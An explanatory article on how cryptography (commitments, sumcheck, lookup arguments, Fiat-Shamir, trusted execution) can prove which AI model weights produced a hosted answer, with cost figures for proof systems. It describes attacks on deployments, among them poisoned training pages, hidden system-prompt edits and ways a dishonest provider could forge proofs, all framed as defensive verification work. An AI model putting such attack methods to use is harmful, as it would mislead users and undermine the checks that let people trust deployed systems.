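# Which trust assumptions in an AI deployment can cryptography remove?

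## What does a user take on trust when a hosted AI model answers?

A hosted AI model runs on computers that its user does not own. The user types text into a web page or program, which sends it over the internet to a company's servers and receives an answer. ChatGPT works this way, as do most AI features in business software. The user sees only the question and the answer, and relies on several companies to do what they advertise in between. Each thing a user relies on but cannot check is a trust assumption.

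A user of a hosted AI model currently cannot tell which model produced a response. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that a routing service may have substituted a cheaper model, or an attacker may have altered the text on its way to the user. Researchers are therefore applying cryptography to AI models, because it can hide data from the people who handle it and let others check claims about data without trusting the person who makes them.

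### One request, five layers

Suppose a hospital wants a specific model to help its doctors check prescriptions. It buys access through a reseller, which is cheaper and offers many models on one bill. A doctor pastes in forty pages of a patient's notes and asks whether a new blood thinner is safe with the drugs the patient already takes. The reseller forwards the request to a provider, the company that runs the model and returns its answers. The provider rents its machines from a data centre. At least three companies therefore handle the notes before the doctor sees an answer, and the company that trained the model may not be one of them.

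A user first takes on trust how their data is handled, starting with the notes themselves. Encryption protects the notes only between one machine and the next, because an ordinary reseller decrypts a request to forward it. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the security company Dragos planted unique fake credentials in two million prompts, sent them to AI services, and watched for anyone who used the credentials. Attackers had broken into three providers. None of them knew until Dragos told them, as Cornelißen reported in *Dragos* (2026), and the earliest break-in went back to mid-July. Some of the stolen requests carried a "zero data retention" flag, which represents a provider's promise not to routinely store text after answering.

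A provider can read the notes without a break-in. In one marketplace, where the lowest-bidding seller gets each request, sellers only had to switch on logging to read and keep customers' prompts, according to anoni.net's Chinese-language report *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026). After the Dragos findings, OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to many providers, removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (the addresses at which providers offer particular models), some only as a precaution. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) adds that the tests showed no breach of OpenRouter. That would not protect the hospital's notes, which had already passed beyond OpenRouter.

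Training data belongs to the same layer, though the developer collected it long before the doctor's question. Suppose someone planted web pages giving a wrong maximum dose for the blood thinner, and the developer's software collected them. The model would then repeat the wrong dose even if every later step worked correctly. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of how cryptographic tools and AI can serve each other, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) warn that developers often train on data without making sure that its sources are trustworthy. They name medical diagnosis as a field where this can cause serious failures.

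The user also takes on trust the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that turn a question into an answer. For most purposes they are the model. The reseller could send the doctor's question to a smaller model, or the provider could run a copy of the right one with its weights stored at lower precision. Seventy billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so the lower-precision copy needs far fewer chips. Its answer about a blood thinner still reads well, but the loss in accuracy can be large. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% on a medical question set through Google's own service and about 37% through three unofficial resellers.

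Even with the right weights, the system prompt can make the advice wrong. The system prompt is the instructions that the provider or the application places before the user's text, and the user usually doesn't see it. A reseller that pays by the length of each answer might add "reply in at most two sentences", which could cut the warning about the patient's kidneys. In May 2025, an unauthorised edit to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok made it bring up South African racial politics in unrelated conversations.

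The serving code is the software that receives the request, runs the model and returns the answer. A provider can also save money by changing what this code does. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for checking commercial AI services, lists among the likely cheats shortening the context (the text the model gets to work from) and reusing a stored answer to a similar earlier request. If the serving code drops the first ten pages of a forty-page patient file and the patient's allergy is on page three, the doctor gets a fluent answer that doesn't take the allergy into account. Serving code also determines what is kept in logs. The Chinese developer MiniMax acknowledged in November 2026 that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from forwarded requests, including zero-retention ones, and had automatically visited some of them. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* also reports MiniMax's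 statement that it switched the mechanism off on the routes it had confirmed, deleted the addresses, and found no other disclosure of prompts to third parties in the requests it examined.

The lowest layer the user has to trust is the hardware. An ordinary chip can compute on the notes only in readable form, however well the companies encrypt them in transit and on disk. Allen and colleagues explain that the lowest-level software in an ordinary computer can also see and control all the programs running above it. A data-centre employee with the right access could copy the notes out of memory while the model processes them, and the provider might never notice.

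### Four things the hospital may want

Integrity means that the stated computation took place. Allen and colleagues write it as *Output = Program(Input)*. Here the input is the doctor's text, the program is the named model with its agreed system prompt and serving code, and the output is the answer on the screen. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, notes in *AViD Workshop 2026* that developers also have a reason to want integrity, since insiders might tamper with a deployed model.

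Confidentiality means that only the people the hospital agreed to can read the notes. A provider can satisfy integrity and still breach confidentiality. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' conversations, some of them sensitive, to improve OpenAI's models. A provider can also keep the notes confidential but run the wrong model on them.

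Confidentiality depends on integrity, though not the other way round. Even a perfectly private connection does not keep the hospital's text confidential if the program receiving it forwards everything to an insurance company, an example that Allen and colleagues use. To be sure of confidentiality, the hospital has to know which program is receiving its text, which is a question of integrity.

Availability means that an answer arrives when the doctor needs one. Cryptography does little for it, since no proof can make a company keep its servers running. Of the 17 unofficial resale services that Zhang and colleagues identified, four had shut down by the time they wrote. Individuals without verifiable identities ran 15 of the 17, so customers who lose service have few places to complain. Secure chips don't help either. NVIDIA's paper on its H100 chip, as quoted in noze's *Cryptographic proofs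 over inference*, puts denial-of-service attacks outside what the chip's protected mode covers. Blockchains achieve high availability by having many machines repeat every computation, which would be prohibitively expensive for a large model.

The last thing a user takes on trust is quality, or whether the model is any good at drug interactions. A proof that the named model produced an answer is equally valid whether the answer is right or wrong. Integrity still matters to quality indirectly. Suppose the hospital tries the model on 500 old cases in March and likes the results. Those results are useful to a doctor in June only if the June answers come from the same weights under the same instructions. Cryptography can't improve the March results, but it can help establish that the weights and instructions are the same.

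### The tools

A **hash** function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, and its output begins 2cf24dba for "hello" but 185f8db3 for "Hello". Anyone can compute a hash quickly, but nobody knows a feasible way to find two different inputs with the same hash. For SHA-256, blind search would take around 2^128 attempts. A hash therefore works as a fingerprint. If the hospital has a file's hash, nobody can swap the file unnoticed.

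A **commitment** is a short published value that fixes some data, so that the data's owner cannot change it later without detection. Suppose a laboratory wants to record on Monday its prediction that a drug trial "works" or "fails", without telling anyone until Friday. If it published only the hash of the word, a rival could hash both words and see which one matched. So the laboratory picks a long random number *r*, publishes *c = H(r, "works")*, where *H* is the hash function, and reveals *r* and the word on Friday. A developer can commit to 140 gigabytes of weights in the same way, and the published value is still only 32 bytes long.

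A **digital signature** ties a statement to whoever holds the secret key used to sign it, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the developer signs the hash of its weights, a provider that downloads them can confirm that it has the genuine file. A signature is evidence of who made a statement, but not that the statement is true. Song objects that when a provider signs a receipt naming the model it ran, the signature comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

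A **Merkle tree** commits to many items at once and lets its owner reveal them one at a time. With four items, the owner hashes each to get *h1* to *h4*, hashes the pairs to get *h12 = H(h1, h2)* and *h34 = H(h3, h4)*, and publishes the root, *H(h12, h34)*. To show later that item 3 was in the original set, the owner reveals item 3, *h4* and *h12*. The checker recomputes the root and compares it with the published one. The number of extra hashes grows only with the logarithm of the number of items, so proving that one record belongs to a set of about a million patient records would take 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

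A **zero-knowledge proof** convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a colour-blind pharmacist has two tablets that look identical to her, and a colleague claims that one is red and the other is green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the tablets were the same colour, the colleague could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, she is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which tablet is red.

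The equivalent for an AI model starts from a published commitment *c*. The provider, as prover, convinces the hospital, as verifier, that there exist weights *W* and a random number *r* such that *c = H(r, W)* and running the model with weights *W* on input *x* gives output *y*. The hospital knows *c*, *x* and *y*, and learns nothing more about *W*. This is called a proof of inference, since "inference" is the usual word for running a trained model. Its central property is soundness, which means that the verifier accepts a false statement with only negligible probability. In practice the prover sends a single message instead of playing twenty rounds. It derives the "coin tosses" from a hash of what it has already written down, which keeps it from choosing convenient ones.

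A **trusted execution environment** (TEE) is a protected part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's operator. Most phones use one to guard the owner's face or fingerprint data. **Attestation** lets a remote user check what software is running inside. The hospital sends a fresh random value, called a nonce, and the chip returns a signed statement containing the nonce and the measurement, which is a hash of the software loaded in the protected environment. The hospital checks the signature against the chip maker's public key, confirms that the nonce matches so that an old reply can't be reused, and compares the measurement with the hash of software it has reason to accept. If these checks pass, the hospital sends the notes, encrypted so that only the program inside can read them.

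Two further tools allow computation on data without exposing it. Under **homomorphic encryption**, a provider can turn an encrypted 2 and an encrypted 3 into an encrypted 5 without holding the key. **Multi-party computation** splits the data among several parties. A hospital with 12 cases of a side effect can split that number into 417, 905 and 690, which add up to 12 when only the last three digits are kept. It keeps one piece and gives one to each of two other hospitals. If all three do this, each can add up the pieces it holds, and the three sums together give the overall total. No single hospital learns another's count, though two that pool what they know can work out the third's.

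Statistical checks need less computation than these methods. They compare a service's behaviour with that of a known copy of the model, and provide evidence but not proof.

### Removing, weakening and moving trust

Removing a trust assumption means that the user no longer needs the named party to be honest. With a sound proof of inference, the hospital will reject any false claim the provider makes about which weights it ran. The hospital still has to believe that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash or break the proof system in some other way. Cryptographers call such a belief a hardness assumption. Nobody has proved the usual hardness assumptions, but anyone may try to refute them, and they don't depend on a company's finances or staff. The hospital has therefore replaced a belief about a firm's conduct with a weaker assumption about mathematics.

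A user can also need less trust while still relying on people. In the schemes that Song describes as refereed delegation, several parties run the same computation, and a procedure settles any disagreement correctly as long as at least one of them is honest. If each of five parties cheats with probability 0.1, independently of the others, all five cheat once in 100,000 times. If the same company secretly owns all five, the probability is again one in ten. The user therefore still has to trust that the parties are independent, which no formula can guarantee.

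With attestation, the hospital no longer relies on the provider's word about its software, but on the chip maker's keys and design. Allen and colleagues note that it must also trust the data-centre operator, because the main server TEEs do not resist an attacker with physical access to the machine. The exchange may still be a good one, as a chip maker gains nothing by giving one hospital a cheaper model. But it leaves many users dependent on a few manufacturers, and the attestation protocol would not stop a manufacturer that colluded with a spy agency from vouching for a fake environment.

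The table lists the tools that might help with each layer. The last column is empty for now because whether a tool removes, weakens or only moves the trust depends on how well it works in practice.

| Layer | What the hospital takes on trust | Tools that bear on it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data: the user's text | Only the agreed parties read the patient's notes | Homomorphic encryption, multi-party computation, TEE with attestation | |
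| Data: training data | The developer trained on the sources it describes, and they were sound | Commitment, Merkle tree, zero-knowledge proof, TEE with attestation | |
| Weights | The named model produced the answer, at full precision | Commitment with zero-knowledge proof, TEE with attestation, statistical checks | |
| System prompt | No hidden instruction distorts the advice | Commitment with zero-knowledge proof, TEE with attestation | |
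| Serving code | The software passes on all forty pages and keeps no improper logs | TEE with attestation, digital signature, Merkle tree | |
| Hardware | The chips compute correctly and leak nothing | Zero-knowledge proof for correctness, homomorphic encryption for secrecy, attestation for the chip's identity | |

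## How can a proof show which weights produced an answer?

The provider has to prove that *y = F(W, x, r)*, where *x* is the doctor's prompt, *y* is the answer, *W* is the committed weights and *F* is the exact procedure for running the model. Here *r* now stands for the random seed used to pick among likely next words. The provider must not be free to choose this seed.

The definition of *F* must also specify where an answer may end. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for models with public weights, requires the last token (a word or piece of a word) to be a stop marker or to fall at an agreed maximum length. Without that rule, any opening portion of a correct answer would also count as correct, so a provider could cut an answer off just before the warning about the patient's kidneys.

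Language models write one token at a time, but the provider doesn't have to prove each step separately. It can run the prompt and the finished answer through the model together and show that the model would have picked each token of the answer given the tokens before it. A prompt of 4,000 tokens and an answer of 96 need a single pass over 4,095 positions, since nothing follows the last token. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also checks the finished text, and explains that encoding the token-by-token generation would make the proof's workload grow with the square of the length or require a computationally heavy model of the computer's memory.

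The hospital could check the equation by running the model itself, but then it would need the weights and the chips. It needs a check that takes far less computation than running the model.

### Checking a product without multiplying

Most of the computation in running a language model is matrix multiplication. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token and multiplies it by grids of weights. In 1977 the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick way to check that such a product is correct.

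Suppose matrix *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The provider claims that their product *C* has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The hospital picks two random numbers, say *v* = (1, 4), and compares *A(Bv)* with *Cv*. *Bv* is (29, 39), so *A(Bv)* is (107, 243). *Cv* is also (107, 243), so the claim passes. If the provider had written 51 instead of 50, *Cv* would have been (107, 247) and the hospital would have rejected the claim. That error goes undetected only when the second random number is 0. If the hospital draws each number from 97 possibilities, any wrong matrix passes with probability at most 1/97.

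Freivalds' test saves more work on larger matrices. Multiplying two 5,120 by 5,120 matrices in the ordinary way takes about 134 billion multiplications. Checking the product with the test takes 79 million, about 1,700 times fewer.

The provider must fix *C* before it learns *v*. If it knew *v* would be (1, 4), it could change the top row of *C* to (23, 21), which also gives 107. All the protocols below depend on the provider committing to something before it learns the random choice that tests it.

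Freivalds' test alone is not enough, because the hospital would need to hold *A*, *B* and *C* to run it. The weights may be secret, and a single answer involves thousands of such matrices.

### The sumcheck protocol

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published the sumcheck protocol in 1992. It lets a prover convince a verifier of the sum of a formula's values over an enormous number of inputs, while the verifier evaluates the formula at only one point.

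The protocol does arithmetic modulo a prime number. Modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, so 100 counts as 3. In this arithmetic, two different polynomials of degree at most *d* agree at no more than *d* points. For example, two different straight lines meet at most once.

Take *g(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂ + x₂*. The provider claims that the values of *g* add up to 9 when *x₁* and *x₂* each run over 0 and 1. The four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the claim is true, but the hospital wants to confirm it without adding them up.

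1. The provider adds up over *x₂* only and leaves *x₁* as a variable *X*. This gives *g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 7X + 1*, which it sends to the hospital.
2. The hospital puts in 0 and 1 and gets 1 + 8 = 9, which matches the claim. It then picks a random challenge, 5. Since 7 × 5 + 1 = 36, the provider now has to show that *g(5, 0) + g(5, 1)* = 36.
3. The provider sends *g(5, X) = 10 + 16X*.
4. The hospital puts in 0 and 1 and gets 10 + 26 = 36, as required. It picks a second random challenge, 3, and computes 10 + 16 × 3 = 58.
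5. The hospital works out *g(5, 3)* for itself: 10 + 45 + 3 = 58. It accepts.

If the provider claims a total of 10, the correct message 7*X* + 1 would fail the first check, so the provider sends 8*X* + 1, which gives 1 + 9 = 10. At the challenge 5, this equals 41 instead of the true value, 36. The provider then needs a second message whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 41, such as 10 + 21*X*. At the challenge 3, that message equals 73, but the hospital computes 58 and rejects the claim.

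The provider's false claim would have passed if the first challenge had been 0, because 8*X* + 1 and 7*X* + 1 are equal there and the provider could have answered truthfully for the rest of the protocol. A false line meets the true one at no more than one of the 97 possible challenges, and there are two rounds, so a false claim passes with probability at most 2/97, or about 2%.

In general, if *g* has *n* variables and degree at most *d* in each, a false polynomial agrees with the true one at no more than *d* points in each round. The chance that a false total survives all *n* rounds is therefore at most *nd/|F|*, where *|F|* is the number of possible challenges. A two per cent chance of missing a false total would make the check useless for a hospital, but Solberg draws the challenges from a set of about 2^124. A sum of a billion terms has 30 variables, so with degree 2 the chance that a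 false total survives is below 2^-118.

The hospital's share of the work grows very slowly, since doubling the number of terms adds only one round. The provider still has to go through every term. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a study of why these proofs require so much computation, describes each round as one pass over the remaining terms that halves their number.

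### From sums to layers

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, so sumcheck applies to it directly. To use sumcheck, the provider and the hospital treat each matrix as a polynomial. With rows and columns numbered from 0, the entries of *A* follow the formula *A(i, k) = 1 + 2i + k*, so row 1, column 1 holds 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Similarly, *B(k, j) = 5 + 2k + j* and *C(i, j) = 19 + 24i + 3j + 4ij*. Every matrix has exactly one such formula in which no variable is squared. For larger matrices, the two parties write the row and column numbers in binary and use one variable per digit, so 8,192 rows take 13 variables.

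The hospital can now ask for the value of *C* at a random point, such as *i* = 2 and *j* = 3. The matrix has no row 2 or column 3, but the formula still gives a value there, 100, which is 3 modulo 97. This uses Freivalds' idea again, because the value mixes all the entries of *C* in random proportions. If the provider alters even one entry, the altered formula agrees with the true one at no more than 2 in 97 points.

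If the product is right, the value 3 must equal *A(2, 0) × B(0, 3) + A(2, 1) × B(1, 3)* modulo 97. The terms are 5 × 8 and 6 × 10, which add up to 100, or 3 modulo 97. The provider sends the polynomial *(5 + X)(8 + 2X) = 40 + 18X + 2X²*. The hospital checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3 modulo 97, then picks the challenge 4. The polynomial's value there is 144, or 47 modulo 97. The provider supports this value by stating that *A(2, 4)* = 9 and *B(4, 3)* = 16, and the hospital confirms that 9 × 16 = 144.

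A claim about the whole product has become one claim about *A* and one about *B*. In a language model, *A* holds the previous step's output, so the claim about *A* becomes the claim to prove about that step. The proof therefore runs backwards from the answer to the prompt, both of which the hospital knows. *B* holds weights, and the claims about weights accumulate until the end.

### Why the model has to use whole numbers

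Everything so far used exact whole numbers, but language models normally run in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. The order of additions can therefore change the result. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding two ones to 256 one at a time gives 256, while adding the ones together first gives 258.

An AI chip adds thousands of products in parallel. How it groups them depends on the kernel (the small program that carries out one operation) and on the size of the batch (the customers' requests it processes together). The same prompt, weights and seed can therefore produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet hours. Most of these differences are tiny, but Solberg points out that one changed token changes every later token. *F(W, x, r)* then has no single value for the provider to prove.

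Most systems avoid the problem by proving an integer version of the model, which uses exact whole-number arithmetic. Xia and colleagues report that the provers they measured all convert models to integers or to fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an agreed scale. In Solberg's version, the weights are whole numbers from -127 to 127 and the scale is a power of two. At a scale of 1/1024, a weight of 0.0371 becomes 38. Whole-number sums are the same in any order, and a fixed rule determines how to round the result.

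The provider then has to serve the integer model to its customers, which reduces accuracy somewhat. Song objects that a provider that keeps serving the floating-point version will sometimes return an answer the integer model would not have given, and will have no valid proof for that answer even though it was honest. Song adds that these failures depend on the model's hidden internal numbers, so someone who sees enough failures learns something about those numbers.

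Song's own design keeps the floating-point model. The provider records the inputs and outputs of each block of the computation. The proof recomputes a block from its recorded inputs and accepts the recorded output if rounding could explain any difference. Errors don't build up across blocks, because each block starts from its recorded inputs. The proof covers only a random sample of blocks and accepts small deviations, so it can rule out large-scale cheating but cannot establish that the answer is exactly right.

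The proof checks equations modulo a prime, so two different integers can count as equal. Modulo 97, for example, a cheating provider could replace a layer's true result of 150 with 53, and every equation in the proof would still hold. Solberg uses a prime just above 2.13 billion, small enough for its numbers to fit in a single machine word, which makes the prover fast. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach about 537 million, and the total in an attention step can reach a billion. These totals are close enough to the prime that every equation needs extra checks to show that both sides stay below it.

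These checks are easy to get wrong. One step in Solberg's system multiplies a number by a power of two, and 130,050 × 2^14 exceeds the prime by 32,767. A provider could therefore present 32,767, which is in the permitted range, as the result. Solberg forged a proof with such a wrapped value. The verifier rejected it, but accepted it once Solberg removed the range check. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a system for proving the small language model GPT-2, uses a far larger prime, in which any intermediate value fits, but arithmetic with such large numbers is slower.

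### Lookup tables for everything else

Models apply nonlinear functions between matrix products, because a chain of matrix products alone could do no more than a single product. One such function is softmax, which is part of the attention step that determines how much each earlier token counts towards the next. Softmax takes the exponential of each earlier token's score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which turns the scores into positive shares.

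An exponential is not a polynomial, so the designers of a proof system list its values in a public table. Suppose the scores are 7, 5 and 4, which are 0, 2 and 3 below the highest score. If the table lists 1,024 × e^-x, rounded to a whole number, for each whole number *x* from 0 upwards, it gives 1,024, 139 and 51. These add up to 1,214, so the shares are about 84%, 11% and 4%. Solberg's table for exponentials has over eight million entries, and other tables cover division, square roots and the activation function, a curve that the model applies to individual numbers inside each layer.

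The table also helps prove that 7 is the highest score. If the provider claimed it was 5, the distance for the first token would be -2, which isn't in the table. The provider can't claim 9 either, because it must show that the claimed highest score is one of the actual scores.

The provider now has to show that every pair of input and output it used appears in the table. In LogUp, a method that Ulrich Haböck published in 2022, it counts how often it used each entry and commits to the counts. Suppose the table holds 2, 5 and 7, and the provider looked up 2, 2 and 5. Then for any *Z*,

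1/(*Z* - 2) + 1/(*Z* - 2) + 1/(*Z* - 5) = 2/(*Z* - 2) + 1/(*Z* - 5) + 0/(*Z* - 7).

The left side has one fraction per lookup, and the right side has one per table entry. If the provider had also used 6, the left side would contain 1/(*Z* - 6), and no choice of counts on the right could match it for every *Z*. The hospital picks *Z* at random after the provider has committed, and the provider proves both totals with more rounds of sumcheck. For a table of pairs, the provider first merges each input and output into one number using another random challenge.

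The method fails if the number of lookups reaches the prime. Modulo 97, using the forbidden value 6 97 times adds 97/(*Z* - 6), which is zero, so the check doesn't detect the cheating. Solberg estimates that a text of 16,384 tokens needs about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times Solberg's prime, and so splits them into groups of at most 2^30 with separate counts.

A table can also be used to check rounding. To show that 1,000 / 16 rounds to 63, the provider shows that 1,000 + 8 - 16 × 63 lies between 0 and 15. It equals 0, so the claim holds. Replacing 63 with 62 gives 16, and replacing it with 64 gives -16, so no other answer passes. The check takes one lookup in a table of the numbers from 0 to 15, and the hospital never has to divide.

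### Tying the last check to the weights

After the last round of sumcheck, the claims about weights still need proof. In the example, the provider must still prove to the hospital that *B(4, 3)* = 16. A Merkle tree lets the provider reveal individual weights, but this value depends on all of them. A polynomial commitment fixes a polynomial and lets its owner prove the polynomial's value at any point someone chooses later.

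One kind works by repeatedly folding a list in half. The weights in *B*, read row by row, are 5, 6, 7 and 8. The straight line that has the value 5 at 0 and 6 at 1 has the value 8 at 3. The second pair, 7 and 8, gives 10 in the same way, so the first fold leaves 8 and 10. The line that has the value 8 at 0 and 10 at 1 has the value 16 at 4, which is the value of the polynomial *B(4, 3)*. A list of 70 billion weights takes 37 folds.

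The hospital has to check that the provider folded honestly without reading all 70 billion numbers. So before committing, the provider lengthens the list with an error-correcting code. It treats the *n* weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and computes the polynomial's values at 2*n* points. Two different such polynomials agree at fewer than *n* points, so changing a single weight changes more than half of the longer list. A few random checks are then likely to find a difference.

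The provider publishes the Merkle root of the stretched list as the public commitment to the weights. When the provider makes a proof, it also commits to the stretched version of each folded list. With this code, two values in one stretched list determine one value in the next, so the hospital opens random positions and checks that each list folds into the one after it. In Solberg's system, a list that is badly wrong passes one spot check with a probability of about 0.72, and all 153 with a probability below 2^-73. Another family of commitments uses elliptic curves. Xia and colleagues describe the published value in these commitments as a weighted sum of millions of points on a curve.

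These checks connect the answer to the weights. The claim about the answer holds only if the claims about each layer hold, and those hold only if the weights have certain values at random points. The provider can prove these values only for the weights it committed to. To use other weights undetected, it would have to find two sets of data with the same hash or get extremely lucky with the challenges.

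The hospital must get the commitment from somewhere other than the provider's server. Otherwise, the provider could commit to a cheaper model and give a valid proof that this model produced the answer. When the weights are public, anyone can recompute the commitment and check that it matches.

### Removing the conversation

So far the hospital has been sending random challenges. Solberg counts about 510,000 of them in a proof for 4,096 tokens, which would be impractical to exchange over a network. This exchange would also convince only the hospital, because an outsider couldn't tell whether the two sides had agreed on the challenges beforehand.

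The Fiat-Shamir transform, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in 1986, replaces the hospital's random choices with a hash function. In the sumcheck example, the provider hashes the statement it is proving together with the claimed sum 9 and its first message, 7*X* + 1, and turns the result into a number below 97, which is the first challenge. It then adds its second message to the data and hashes again to get the next challenge. Anyone with the finished proof can recompute the hashes and check that the provider used the right challenges. The statement has to include the commitment, the prompt and the answer, because a cheating provider could see the challenges and then alter anything left out of the hash.

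The provider can't predict which challenge a message will produce, but it can change the message and try again in private as often as it likes. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, a false proof would take about 50 attempts, and nobody would see the failures. A non-interactive proof therefore needs a far smaller error probability than an interactive one. In Solberg's analysis, a cheat who computes *Q* hashes has at most about a *Q* × 2^-103 chance of success, so even 2^60 hashes would give a chance of at most about 2^-43. Part of that margin comes from making the provider compute about a billion otherwise useless hashes before it learns which positions the spot checks will open.

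Anthropic calls the kind of proof it is developing a zkSNARK. "SN" stands for "succinct" and "non-interactive", and "zk" stands for "zero knowledge", which the steps so far do not provide.

### Hiding the weights

When the provider sends 7*X* + 1 in the sumcheck, the hospital learns two partial sums of *g*. In a real proof such sums depend on the weights, so the messages reveal information about them. In 2017 Alessandro Chiesa, Michael Forbes and Nicholas Spooner showed how to mask these messages with a second, random polynomial.

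Suppose the provider picks *s(x₁, x₂) = 20 + 31x₁ + 8x₂* at random, commits to it, and states that its four values add up to 158, or 61 modulo 97. The provider receives a random multiplier, 10, and runs the sumcheck on *g + 10s* instead of *g*. The total should be 9 + 10 × 61, which is 37 modulo 97. The provider's first message is now 45*X* + 93 instead of 7*X* + 1. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 37, so the hospital can check it as before. Because the numbers in *s* are random, every other line with that total was equally likely, and the hospital learns nothing new about *g* from the message. The mask *s* doesn't help with cheating, because the provider had to state both totals before it learned the multiplier.

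The spot checks also leak information, because each one opens a few values computed from the real weights. *Sable* has no masking, and Solberg calculates that a client who collected about 19,000 of its proofs could recover every weight by solving linear equations. *Sable* is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public. For a secret model, the provider can mix random numbers into the weights before stretching and committing to them, so that a limited number of opened values fit any set of weights equally well. The provider also adds a random value to each leaf of the Merkle tree, as the laboratory did to its prediction.

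FlashProve, Anthropic's system, hides the weights of the model it proves, but its randomness can run out. According to Solberg, one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs. After that, the provider needs a new commitment to the same weights, and its users need a way to know the weights haven't changed.

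## What do proofs of inference cost, and what do they leave out?

Most of the extra work needed for a proof is done by the provider's GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI models). Proving times have fallen fast. In 2024, a proof for a model with 13 billion weights took 13 minutes. In November 2026, two systems produced proofs for larger models on a single GPU in one to two minutes per request.

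### From GPT-2 to 400 billion weights

zkLLM, which Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang published in 2024, proved one pass of Meta's LLaMa-2-13B over 2,048 tokens. It took 803 seconds on an A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, and Xia and colleagues list its proofs at under 200 kilobytes. zkGPT followed in 2025 with GPT-2, a 2019 model with only 124 million weights, and needed 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor. Gailly and colleagues object that zkGPT proves a single token and that zkLLM covers only particular parts of the computation, such as softmax.

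Their own system, DeepProve, covers every token of the reply. On ordinary server processors, it proves 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for the 270-million-weight version of Google's Gemma 3. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. DeepProve is 20 to 60 times faster than its predecessors, but neither GPT-2 nor this version of Gemma 3 is large enough to be much use to a hospital.

FlashProve works at a more useful size. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion weights. One H100 GPU with 24 processor cores and about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory proves about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request, the longest FlashProve accepts, is 18.8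 megabytes. Checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, and needs no GPU. The provider also spends 39 minutes committing to the weights before the first proof. The only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve proves that many in nine seconds when it has a full batch.

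Part of this speed comes from the model. Maverick is a mixture of experts, whose layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, and each token passes through only a few of them. Each token uses about 17 billion of the 400 billion weights, and the proving work grows with the number used. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, names two further choices. FlashProve proves finished requests in batches, and it loads weights from ordinary memory as needed, so they don't all have to fit on the GPU.

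Sable, Solberg's system, handles a smaller model but proves more of the reply. Its main test model is Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba that uses all 32.5 billion of its weights for every token. On one RTX PRO 6000, an NVIDIA GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory, a proof for 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds. The proof is 141 megabytes (134.8 MiB) and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. It covers every generated token, where the reply stops, and, if the model picks words at random, the use of the agreed seed.

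A Sable proof covering four requests of 4,096 tokens takes 253 seconds, while one covering a single request of 16,384 tokens takes 398 seconds, although the total length is the same. The attention step compares each token with all the earlier ones in its request, so a request four times as long needs about sixteen times as many comparisons.

### Fifty times what?

Anthropic reports that FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally, and Solberg reports 41 to 50 times for Sable. The baseline for a normal run differs between the two.

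| System and model | Ordinary inference used for comparison | GPU time of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 8-bit floating point in vLLM, a widely used serving program, on eight H100s | 72 times |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | The same, at the heaviest load tested | 94 times |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | Solberg's own program for serving the integer model | 50 times |
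| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B, 16,384 tokens | The same | 41 times |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 8-bit floating point in SGLang, another widely used serving program | About 90 times |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 4,096 tokens | Solberg's own program for serving the integer model | 17 times |

A proof's overhead relative to inference looks smaller when the inference baseline is slow. Solberg's program takes 1.86 seconds for the 4,096-token test request, while SGLang takes about 1.06. Against fast 8-bit serving, the ratio of proving to inference is around 90 for both proof systems. The 17 in the last row is low mainly because Solberg's program is slow at generating text with that model, a mixture of experts. Counting only the time taken to read the prompt raises the ratio to 41.

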